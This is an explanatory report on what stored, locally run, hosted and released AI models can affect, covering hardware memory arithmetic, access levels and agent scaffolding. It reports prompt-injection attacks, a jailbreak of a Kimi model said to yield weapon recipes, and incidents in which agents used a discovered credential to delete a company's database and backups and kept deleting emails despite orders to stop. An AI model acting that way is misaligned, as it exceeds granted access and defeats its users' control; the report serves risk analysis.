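# Stored, locally run and released AI models: how hardware, access and deployment limit what a model can do

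## What must be in place before an AI model can do anything?

When nobody is running it, an AI model such as GPT-5 or Claude is a set of files on a disk. The files consist mostly of weights, the numbers a model learned in training. These set the strength of each connection in a neural network and so determine the output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet anyone with access to the disk can copy the files much as they would copy a film.

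A model file does nothing by itself. What the model can affect depends on the hardware that runs it, the software, passwords and connections people give it, and the people or systems that respond to its output. Who can watch it or switch it off depends largely on whose machines it runs on.

### From a stored file to an action

Suppose a small brewery wants a model to order a replacement pump, and has the model's weights on a disk in its office. The model is dormant, meaning its weights are stored but no computer is running them, so nobody can ask it anything yet.

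To change that, the brewery needs a computer with enough memory to hold the weights, and a program that carries out the model's arithmetic in the right order. Hardware can be a barrier. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that published components are of no use until people have the practical means to use them. One of their examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, needs at least 405 gigabytes of memory even at reduced precision, though some small models run on a personal computer. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, but once loaded it produces no output until it receives input.

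The input to a model is called the prompt, and running a trained model to produce output is called inference. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Inference does not change the weights, so anything that carries over from one exchange to the next is in the text or in files that other software keeps. The brewery can now type in the old pump's specifications and get back a decent letter to a supplier, but a person still has to send it.

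Text alone is enough for some kinds of harm, since a reader can act on it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to drop its restrictions. Mindgard says the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin. It is unclear whether the recipes would have worked, since the description is Mindgard's own, and somebody would still have had to follow them.

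To let a model take actions, programmers put it inside more software, called scaffolding. The prompt includes a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the output contains a request in that format, the scaffolding runs the corresponding command, adds the result to the text and starts inference again. A model placed in software that lets it act in a loop like this is an agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent in much the same way, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools. The loop makes an agent persistent, because a failed command comes back as text and the next round of inference can produce a different attempt without a person stepping in. The model itself still produces only text, and it needs the scaffolding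 to turn that text into actions.

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a 2025 meeting of about 140 experts, sorts tools by function. Some, such as a database lookup or a web search, let a model perceive its surroundings. Others, such as a calculator or a scratchpad, help it reason. The tools that bear most on safety let it act, by running code, operating a website, making a phone call, moving a robotic arm or handing work to another agent. With a few of these tools, the brewery's agent can search the maintenance records, work out which pump fits and write an order into a file, all on one computer.

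Most useful tasks on a computer require an account. An agent can prepare an order, for example, but the purchasing system will reject it without a login, and the supplier will want payment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare two systems that a company might build from the same model. A customer chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers, while a research system for staff might be able to run code there, change experimental code and launch training runs. The weights are identical, so the difference in risk comes from the permissions and from how many safeguards the company leaves on. (A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use, whether trained into the model or placed around it.) Some organisations therefore apply an old security rule to agents, giving each one only the permissions its task needs. Flaws in the software that checks logins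 can undermine this rule, and an agent that can run code can use that ability to look for them.

Without a network connection, all of this stays within the machine and whatever is wired to it. A connection extends the agent's reach to any service that accepts its traffic, but it also exposes the model to text written by other people. A web page can contain sentences written to look like instructions, and once the scaffolding pastes the page into the prompt, the model may produce output that follows them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. NIST therefore combines two distinctions: whether a tool can only read or can also change things, and whether the agent works among trusted or untrusted sources. An agent that looks up passages in the brewery's own manuals is at the low-risk end. A research agent that reads the open web takes in untrusted text but cannot change what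 it finds there. An agent with full use of a computer in an untrusted setting is at the high-risk end. Sandboxing reduces the risk, for instance by cutting off the internet or limiting which files the software can touch.

Even then, the pump arrives only if someone at the supplier processes the order. The counterparties NIST lists for an agent are people who are not its users, web services and servers, machinery, login systems and other agents. Any of them can refuse a request, delay it, ask for confirmation or comply without checking. Their response often determines whether the action can be undone. The brewery can restore an overwritten file from a backup, but it cannot take back an email that a supplier has already read. In January 2026, NIST asked the industry, among other questions, how far operators can roll back an agent's unwanted actions.

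These steps are in this order partly for convenience. A model always needs hardware and some input. Each of the other steps independently extends what it can do. For example, a model can control a robotic arm without internet access, use many websites without a password, and write a persuasive letter without running as an agent.

### Deployment and release

The steps from file to action are the same whoever runs the model. Access is a separate matter, and the terms for it are confusing, partly because people use the same word for a model and the product built around it. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Deployment means putting a system to use. Release means making a model available outside its developer, which can be done in two ways.

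With a hosted model, the developer or another provider keeps the weights on its servers and lets people send prompts through an app or a programming interface (API) that other software can call. Policy writers use the term structured access for letting people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them its weights. If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight. Many people call such models open source, which is usually wrong because most developers don't release the training code and data.

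Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, starting with models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo. Next come access through an app alone (the image generator Midjourney), access through an API (Claude 4) and an API that also lets customers train the model further (GPT-5). At the fifth level, users can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. A few developers also publish data and code, with or without restrictions on use. The largest jump is to downloadable weights, because people can then run the model without going through the developer.

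A locally run model runs on hardware its user controls. Solaiman and colleagues use "self-hosting" more broadly, to include renting a machine from a cloud company. The renter chooses the model and software, but someone else owns the hardware and can shut it off.

Internal deployment happens before any release, or without one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper add that the system must be doing useful work, which excludes systems still being built. That exclusion is reasonable for legal purposes, but an account of what a model can affect should cover testing as well as use, because a model under test is running, often with tools, on machines that outsiders cannot reach.

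### Five states of a model

The states in the table can overlap. A developer may keep a backup of a model's weights on disk while using the same weights internally and selling access to them through an API.

| State | Who can run the model | What it can reach | Who can watch it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Whoever holds the file and has suitable hardware | Nothing while it stays in storage | There is no activity to watch; the holder can log access to the file | The holder can lock or delete this copy, but not copies elsewhere |
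| Locally run | Whoever controls the hardware | Whatever that person connects, from nothing to the whole internet | That person; normally not the developer | That person |
| Internally deployed | The developer's staff, and sometimes its other AI systems | Often the company's code, data and computing clusters | The developer; outsiders see what it discloses | The developer |
| Hosted | The provider, in answer to users' prompts | Tools that the provider offers and tools that customers attach | The provider; each customer sees its own use | The provider, for one account or for everyone |
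| Weights published | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | Whatever each operator connects | Each operator, for its own copy; nobody for all copies | Each operator, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, but its actions can take place elsewhere. A customer's scaffolding can send a prompt over the API, receive a command in reply and run it on the customer's computer, using the customer's passwords. The provider sees the text that passes through the API but may not see what happens when the command runs.

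The last two columns record who could watch or stop a model, not whether they do. A hosted provider is best placed to do both. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development and, according to CBS News, banned and reported the accounts. A developer that has published its model's weights has no accounts to ban. Websites where people share code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a model down, though this does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues think such removals are a significant barrier for casual misusers.

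### "Local", "unreleased" and "released"

A local model runs on hardware its user controls, but it isn't necessarily offline. A laptop that runs a model usually has an internet connection too, and an agent on it can browse, send messages and call other services if the owner allows it. A local model can therefore have the same reach as a hosted one, with less oversight. Solaiman and colleagues describe locally hosted models as harder or impossible to monitor, especially compared with models on a provider's servers.

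An unreleased model may also be in heavy use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an experimental OpenAI model, unavailable to the public, that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Claude has a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Companies may run such systems with fewer safeguards than their public products, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, concluded in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests a developer runs just before release cannot catch harm that happens during training or internal use.

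It is hard to say how common the riskier arrangements are, because much of the public evidence consists of remarks by company heads, who have reasons to make their models sound impressive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than on external release.

Finally, a developer can release a model without making its weights public. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paying customers worldwide, but no customer could run either model on their own machines. A headline about a "release" therefore leaves out whether the developer can still reverse its decision, which determines most of the entries in the table. The developer can add a filter to a hosted model or withdraw it at any time. Once the weights are published, users can keep running the old version even if the developer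 puts out a safer one.

### The limits of dormancy

A stored model takes no action and is in that sense the safest entry in the table, but whoever holds the weights can start it or schedule a computer to start it later. They can also copy it. The copy is as capable as the original, which stays in place and shows no sign of the copying. Encryption helps because a copy is useless without the key, but somebody must have the key to run the model.

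Someone who copies a model's weights does not get the passwords, tools and network connections of the system around the model, and has to supply their own. The copy also lacks the protection of any filters that the provider runs on its servers. It keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but the new holder can try to train them out.

In each state, someone can run the model and someone may be able to stop it. The remaining question is how much each can do in practice. How many people own hardware that can run a capable model, and does a model run on someone's own machine stay there? How much of its customers' activity can a provider see, and what happens when an unreleased model escapes its test environment? Can the model file leak? Once anyone can download the weights, how much danger does that add beyond what was already available? Which of the five states do laws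 cover, if a government can no longer reach every copy?

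## What hardware does it take to run a capable model?

Running a capable model can take anything from a laptop to a cabinet of datacentre chips, depending on the model and how long the user is willing to wait. The computer's most important properties are the size of its memory, which determines which models fit, and the speed at which the processor can read that memory, which determines how fast a model produces text. Anyone can use simple arithmetic to estimate whether a model will fit and how fast it will run.

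### Fitting a model into memory

People measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which for this purpose means the number of weights. Multiplying the parameters by the bits that each weight takes up, and dividing by eight because a byte has eight bits, gives the size in bytes. Running the model takes some working memory on top:

memory needed = (parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8) + working memory

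A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per weight, a common format for published models (32 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 64 billion bytes). Solaiman and colleagues estimate working memory at around 20% of the model's size, which brings the total to about 77 GB. That just fits on an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 GB and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. The H100 is a datacentre GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that runs most large models. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 16 GB, or about 19 GB with working memory, and fits on a desktop graphics card with 24 GB.

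Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number has 16, so the software has to round the weights. To limit the loss of quality, it usually gives each small block of weights its own scaling factor and keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The loss at 4 bits is small. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, puts it at 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks on which the article's models score between 10 and 47.

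Working memory can need more than the 20% allowed for it. A language model computes intermediate values for every token it has read or produced, and the software stores them to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The memory this takes grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, Llama 3.1 405B needs 123 GB for these values at its maximum text length of 128,000 tokens. That is 30% of the model's own size at 8 bits per weight.

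### Kimi K3 and mixture-of-experts models

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is one of the largest models anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes it as the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The chipmaker AMD (2026) gives a more precise count of about 2.78 trillion parameters and explains how to fit the model on one of its machines.

At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up about 5.6 terabytes (TB). Moonshot stores most of the weights at 4 bits, and the published files come to 1.56 TB. This is more than the 1.39 TB that the memory rule gives for a model stored entirely at 4 bits, because the files also contain scaling factors and some parts that Moonshot left at 16 bits. The 4-bit version is the original, so users lose nothing by running it. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot used 4-bit weights during the later stages of training so that the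 model would work well with them.

AMD's machine has eight GPUs with 288 GiB of memory each. (A gibibyte, or GiB, is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) No single GPU can hold the model, so the software cuts each large block of weights into eight slices and loads one onto each GPU. Each GPU also stores a copy of some smaller parts, which brings its weights to about 191 GiB. AMD calculates that a text of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, would add about 14 GiB per GPU. That leaves about 83 GiB on each GPU for overheads not included in the calculation. AMD's own test run used a much lower limit of about 16,000 tokens.

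Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small fraction of its weights for any one token. Nearly every one of its 93 layers contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks 16 of them for each token. Including the parts that every token passes through, the model uses about 103 billion parameters per token, less than 4% of the total.

This design reduces computation but not memory use. The next token may need a different 16 experts, so the machine has to keep all 896 experts in every layer loaded. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Intelligence per Watt* that the active parameters determine speed and power use, while the total determines storage. Kimi K3's figure of 103 billion active parameters therefore makes it sound much easier to run than it is.

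### How fast the model runs

To produce a token, the processor has to read from memory every weight that works on that token. When one person is using the model, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a rough speed limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read in a second. The most expensive MacBook Pro of 2026 has a bandwidth of 614 GB per second, according to the Hugging Face article. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight is 16 GB, so if the processor reads every weight for each token, it can generate at most 614 ÷ 16, or about 38 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read. At 16 bits, the same laptop could generate fewer than 10, so quantisation makes a model faster as well as smaller.

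The estimate is reasonably accurate in practice. For a 70-billion-parameter model that reads about 40 GB per token, the previous MacBook had a ceiling of just under 14 tokens per second, and Hugging Face gives a range of 8 to 12. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120B ran at 40 to 60 tokens per second on the same laptop. It has 117 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token.

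On AMD's machine, each GPU holds about 181 GB of Kimi K3's expert weights and about 24 GB of its other weights. Each token uses 16 of every 896 experts, or roughly 3.2 GB of the expert weights, and nearly all of the other weights. The GPU therefore has to read about 27.5 GB per token. It can read 8,000 GB per second, which limits it to about 290 tokens per second. The real speed is lower, partly because the eight GPUs have to exchange results in every layer.

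AMD published no speeds of its own. A user's post on Moonshot AI's page for the model cites tests with vLLM, a program for serving models, on NVIDIA GPUs with about the same amount of memory. The GPUs generated 118 tokens per second for each user, and 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. One reading of the weights can then yield several tokens, so the speed can exceed the simple ceiling.

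### Storing, running, renting and serving

Keeping a copy of Kimi K3 takes a 2 TB drive. Tom's Hardware's *The GPU benchmarks hierarchy 2026* (2026) reports that prices of solid-state drives and computer memory doubled or tripled in a year, but a drive still costs very little next to a datacentre GPU. Almost anyone can keep the weights, including people who can't yet run them.

Running the model slowly takes less memory than the rule suggests. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from a company that makes tools for running models locally, recommends having about as much memory as the size of the model file, but adds that the model still works with less, only more slowly. A developer's post on Hugging Face describes the extreme case, in which a laptop runs Kimi K3 by fetching the experts each token needs from its internal drive, roughly 17 GB per token. If the drive reads 7 GB per second, each token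 takes at least 2.4 seconds and a 500-token answer takes at least 20 minutes. That is far too slow for an agent that has to run inference hundreds of times, but someone who wants a single answer badly enough could wait.

Compression reduces the memory a model needs but can make it less accurate. Unsloth has published a "1-bit" version of Kimi K3 that takes up 594 GB and a "2-bit" version that takes up 861 GB, though these sizes work out at about 1.7 and 2.5 bits per weight. The company gives their "top-1 accuracy" as about 79% and 90%, which presumably means how often the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's. If so, the smaller version differs on about one token in five, a serious loss over a long task. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a hobbyist's set-up that ran an 817 GB version across four desktop Macs with 512 GB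 of memory each.

Running a model of this class at full quality and a useful speed requires either an organisation's budget or a rented machine. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the eight GPUs for DeepSeek v3, a smaller model, would cost $256,000, excluding servers. Renting removes the upfront cost. If a machine for Kimi K3 rented for, say, $40 an hour and produced 118 tokens per second for one user, a million tokens would cost about $94.

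Sharing the machine makes each token much cheaper, because one reading of the weights can serve many people. AMD's settings allow 64 conversations at once. If the router picked experts at random, the 64 tokens in each pass would together need about two thirds of the experts, and each GPU would read about 148 GB per pass instead of 27.5 GB. Each user would then get at most 54 tokens per second instead of 290, but the total would rise twelvefold, to about 3,500. A provider with enough customers to keep its machines full can therefore charge far less per token than a lone user would pay to run the same model.

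Serving many users at once also takes many machines. At 64 conversations per machine, 5,000 simultaneous users would need about 80 machines, or 640 GPUs. AMD chose its settings for a first test, so a well-tuned service would fit more users on each machine, but the number of GPUs would still grow with the number of users.

These differences are why Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability from accessibility. Kimi K3 is available to anyone with an internet connection and a large enough drive. Far fewer people can run it at a useful speed, and some who could afford the hardware lack the skill to set it up. Both barriers disappear when a company hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it, though the user then comes under the host's oversight. Cloud companies also give new customers free credits, which malicious users can exploit, as Solaiman and colleagues note.

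### What a home computer can run

Few individuals need a model as large as Kimi K3. A much smaller one would probably be enough for the brewery's pump order. How far hardware limits individuals therefore depends on how good small models are.

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the best models of any kind with models that fit on one top gaming GPU, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. Across several benchmarks, the models that fit on the GPU matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG AI Research published in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. By August 2025 GPT-5 had reached 85%.

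Epoch AI cautions that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on about a million questions closer to everyday use, half of them real ChatGPT prompts. The share that the best of these models could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. A ChatGPT prompt counted as handled if an AI judge rated the answer at least as good as one from a much larger open-weight model. They generously count gpt-oss-120B as local, although it needed a computer with 128 GB of memory. The study's main results also cover only single questions, whereas an agent has to get many steps right in a row.

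According to the Hugging Face article, the MacBook Pro's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB between May 2024 and May 2026, while the score of the best open-weight model that ran on one at 5 tokens per second or more rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but nothing shows that a model with a score of 20 is twice as intelligent as one with a score of 10. The scores also come from uncompressed versions on providers' servers, and the top model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits on the laptop only with most of its weights compressed to about 2 bits each.

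The runner-up, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 and takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it would also fit on a gaming card. The article does not measure how far such models lag behind the most capable models of the day. The lag must be at least as long as that of the best open-weight models of any size, which Epoch AI puts at an average of four months since January 2026.

A small model may need more tokens than a large one to reach the same answer. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, scored a point above one with 753 billion parameters. His explanation is that a smaller model has memorised less and has to make up for it with longer reasoning. If so, a home computer would have to produce the extra tokens at a lower speed.

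### Getting more from the same weights

With the same weights, a model is more likely to succeed at a hard task when its agent loop runs longer, because it can try more approaches. This requires only more inference, which means more hardware or more time.

A mathematics benchmark from September 2026 gives an idea of how much difference this makes. It consists of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom considered important and difficult, chosen from his online catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős. To get credit, an agent must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable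 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same pre-release version of Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
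| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Solving these five problems took over $220,000 of computation, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI stresses that five out of 68 is not a score, because the budgets, set-ups and numbers of attempts varied. These differences also make it hard to separate the effect of a longer attempt from that of a second or third try, though both probably helped. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, and Astra failed twice on problem 548 and twice on problem 571.

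Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, comes closest to a clean comparison between budgets. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a benchmark run with an official limit of $300 per attempt. The software metered Astra at another model's lower prices, so an attempt could actually cost about $550. Astra disproved problem 1 in that run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score because it cost more than $300. An official limit of $405 would have raised the score from two problems to three.

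Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", and they ask for a systematic test. In their own data, however, 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems solved none of them, which suggests a limit. The task also suits repeated attempts unusually well, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so a failed attempt costs only money. Extra attempts are worth less on tasks where right answers are hard to tell from wrong ones.

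Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from all sources. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. OpenAI used a different model, so extra computation alone cannot explain the increase.

Token prices can be used to convert these budgets into running time on specific hardware. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Astra at $50 per million output tokens, so $300 pays for at most 6 million tokens. The MacBook, running its 32-billion-parameter model at the ceiling of 38 tokens per second, would take nearly two days to produce that many. The full $220,000 would pay for up to 4.4 billion tokens. One eight-GPU machine running Kimi K3 at its shared ceiling of 3,500 tokens per second would take about two weeks to produce them, and the laptop would take more than three and a half years. Someone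 who obtains a model's weights but has little hardware can therefore use only part of the model's capability.

### How long the limits last

Hardware limits how fast a model runs, how many copies can run at once and how many people they can serve. It is a weak barrier to running one copy slowly, and it gets weaker every year for any given level of capability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses price data from April 2024 to October 2025 to estimate that, for models with the best combinations of price and performance, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. If that continued, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years.

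Some of the decline comes from competition between providers and cheaper chips. Better algorithms account for an estimated factor of about 3 per year. Higher component prices can slow the trend for a while, as memory prices have in 2026, but they are unlikely to reverse it, because laptop models became much better in two years without any increase in the laptop's memory.

The cost of using the best available model has not fallen in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because the newest models are larger and produce more reasoning. Capabilities that need a datacentre today may need only a gaming computer in a year or two, but the best models will be more capable by then.

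The advantage of scale looks likely to last longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Most of that growth goes to organisations that can buy thousands of chips, which is also why governments restrict chip exports to slow a rival's AI programme. The cost of hardware therefore gives little protection against a harm that takes one good answer, such as a working recipe for a weapon, but more and longer-lasting protection against one that takes thousands of agents working at once.

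## Does running a model on your own machine contain it?

Running a model on a personal laptop does not by itself contain it. The user chooses which files, accounts and networks the model can access, and may give it access to everything they own. The user is also normally the only person who can see what the model does, so if they want to do harm with it, there is no provider to notice.

### One model in three set-ups

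Meta published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model for agents, in August 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* download page, the smaller compressed version is a 16.8 GB file that fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and can run without a network connection. Suppose the brewery that needs a new pump installs it on the manager's laptop.

At first she uses it only for chat, with the Wi-Fi off, so it can cause harm only if she acts on what it says. She might order the wrong pump because the model made up a part number, or follow its bad advice about which cleaning chemicals are safe to mix.

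She then lets the model, still offline, read and edit the folder of maintenance records so that it can write the order itself. It can now overwrite ten years of repair history. If the folder contains the payroll, some of the payroll data could end up in a letter she later emails without checking.

To have the model place the order too, she turns the Wi-Fi back on and installs OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. According to *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, a 2026 security analysis, OpenClaw's basic tools can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and read, write and edit files. OpenClaw can also control a browser. She gives it her own, which stores her passwords and is logged in to her email, the supplier's website and the bank. The agent can now order and pay for the pump, but it can also pay the wrong company or send the customer list to a stranger. OpenClaw's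 developers warn in *Browser control risks* that the model can get into any account the browser is logged in to, and they recommend a separate browser profile with the password manager turned off.

With the same weights throughout, the possible damage grew from a wrong pump to an empty bank account.

An online agent can start a second copy of its model on another machine. In a demonstration in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Muse Glimmer deploys itself on rented servers at the user's request, using the user's account. Switching off the user's laptop then doesn't stop the copy on the servers.

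### Untrusted text and the limits on an agent

Most of these failures could be accidental, but an online agent also reads text that strangers wrote. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* recommends that, until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The manager's browser agent has all three. A supplier's web page could contain hidden instructions to forward the customer list, which the agent could do because it has both the list and an email account.

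The offline agent can also break the rule if the folder contains documents from outsiders. An instruction injected through one of those documents could make the agent damage the files, but the agent couldn't send them anywhere.

Muse Glimmer is fairly easy to manipulate in this way. Meta reports that attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time on Siren AgentDojo, a test of how often injected instructions work against an agent. The rate was 25.6% for Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B, so Muse Glimmer is not unusual among models of its size. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 28.4% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

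OpenClaw has defences against this, but the user has to turn some of them on. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 forensic study of OpenClaw, describes an optional sandbox that blocks network access and stops commands from altering its file system, and a feature that holds risky actions until a person approves them. Meta also recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action.

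Limits outside the agent's own software are harder to get around. OpenClaw's browser tool blocks addresses on the user's private network by default, but its developers admit that some traffic can bypass the block and that stopping all of it requires a separate control on the network itself.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes OpenClaw as software that can take in untrusted text, download and run code from outside, and act with whatever credentials its user assigns. TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is unsuited* quotes the company's advice to treat it as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and to keep it off ordinary workstations. Microsoft suggests running it in a virtual machine or on a separate device, with no main work accounts attached. The last condition matters most because a separate computer does little to protect an inbox that the user connects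 to it.

### What disconnection leaves open

Cutting the network connection is a much stronger limit than any instruction in a prompt, because it works no matter what text the model produces. The agent can't read a malicious web page, use an online account, send a file or start a copy on someone else's server, and outsiders can't reach the model.

Disconnecting the machine from the internet doesn't protect the files on it, and may only delay some other effects. An agent with a command line could save a script that runs when the machine next goes online. To prevent this, the user has to keep the machine offline or check what the agent has left behind before reconnecting.

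Disconnecting a model also doesn't stop a person from carrying out its advice. Meta rates Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, and considers it unlikely to enable new threats because larger open-weight models are more capable. On some tests the difference is small. Muse Glimmer scored 80.2% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, while Kimi K3, which has more than 90 times as many parameters, scored 81.9%. These scores don't show that either model could help someone make a weapon. But Muse Glimmer can run on an offline laptop, so nobody except the user will see whatever help it gives.

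### Local agents with hosted models

Many "local" agents run only their scaffolding on the user's computer and send their prompts to a hosted model. OpenClaw works with either a local or a hosted model, and its tools have the same access in both cases.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database to an agent of this kind on 24 April 2026. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It searched unrelated files and found an access token with full permissions. It then deleted the live database and the backups with a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

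OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the more recent data, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, its founder, Jer Crane, replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." There is little difference when an agent can search files, because any password it can read in effect gives it access.

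A locally run model with the same tools and token could have done the same damage. The hosted model's provider could have seen the text, but a delete command from a software company's own agent looks much like ordinary work, and nine seconds is too short for a person to step in.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had trouble stopping an OpenClaw agent that she had connected to her inbox and told to ask for approval before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent tried to delete emails anyway and continued despite repeated commands to stop, until she ended it at the Mac mini it was running on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Neither entry names the model, so it is unclear whether the model ran locally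 or on a remote server.

Yue said her instruction was lost during context compaction, when the software replaces older text with a shorter version because a conversation has become too long for the model. This could happen more often with local models, because users whose machines are short of memory tend to set a lower limit on the length of the text. A restriction on the agent's permissions, such as not allowing it to delete emails, would survive compaction. Because the computer was within reach, Yue could stop the agent without anyone else's cooperation.

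### Servers left open to the internet

The owner of a local model may also accidentally let other people use it. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts requests only from the same computer unless the user changes one setting. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the security company SentinelOne's research team) and the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for Ollama servers that anyone online could reach.

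Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Far fewer were online at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a persistent group of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of the observations. Depending on the classification method, between a third and just over half of the hosts were on the kind of telecom networks that serve homes.

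More than 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calling. SentinelLABS takes this to mean that they can run code and connect to other systems, and considers it the most severe risk in the study. The figure probably overstates how many could do so, because Ollama reports whether a model can produce tool requests and returns those requests to the software that sent the prompt. A stranger who connects to such a server therefore gets a model that can operate the stranger's own tools. To act on the owner's files or accounts, the stranger would need to reach an agent or other software that the owner had given access to them, and the scans didn't establish how often that was possible.

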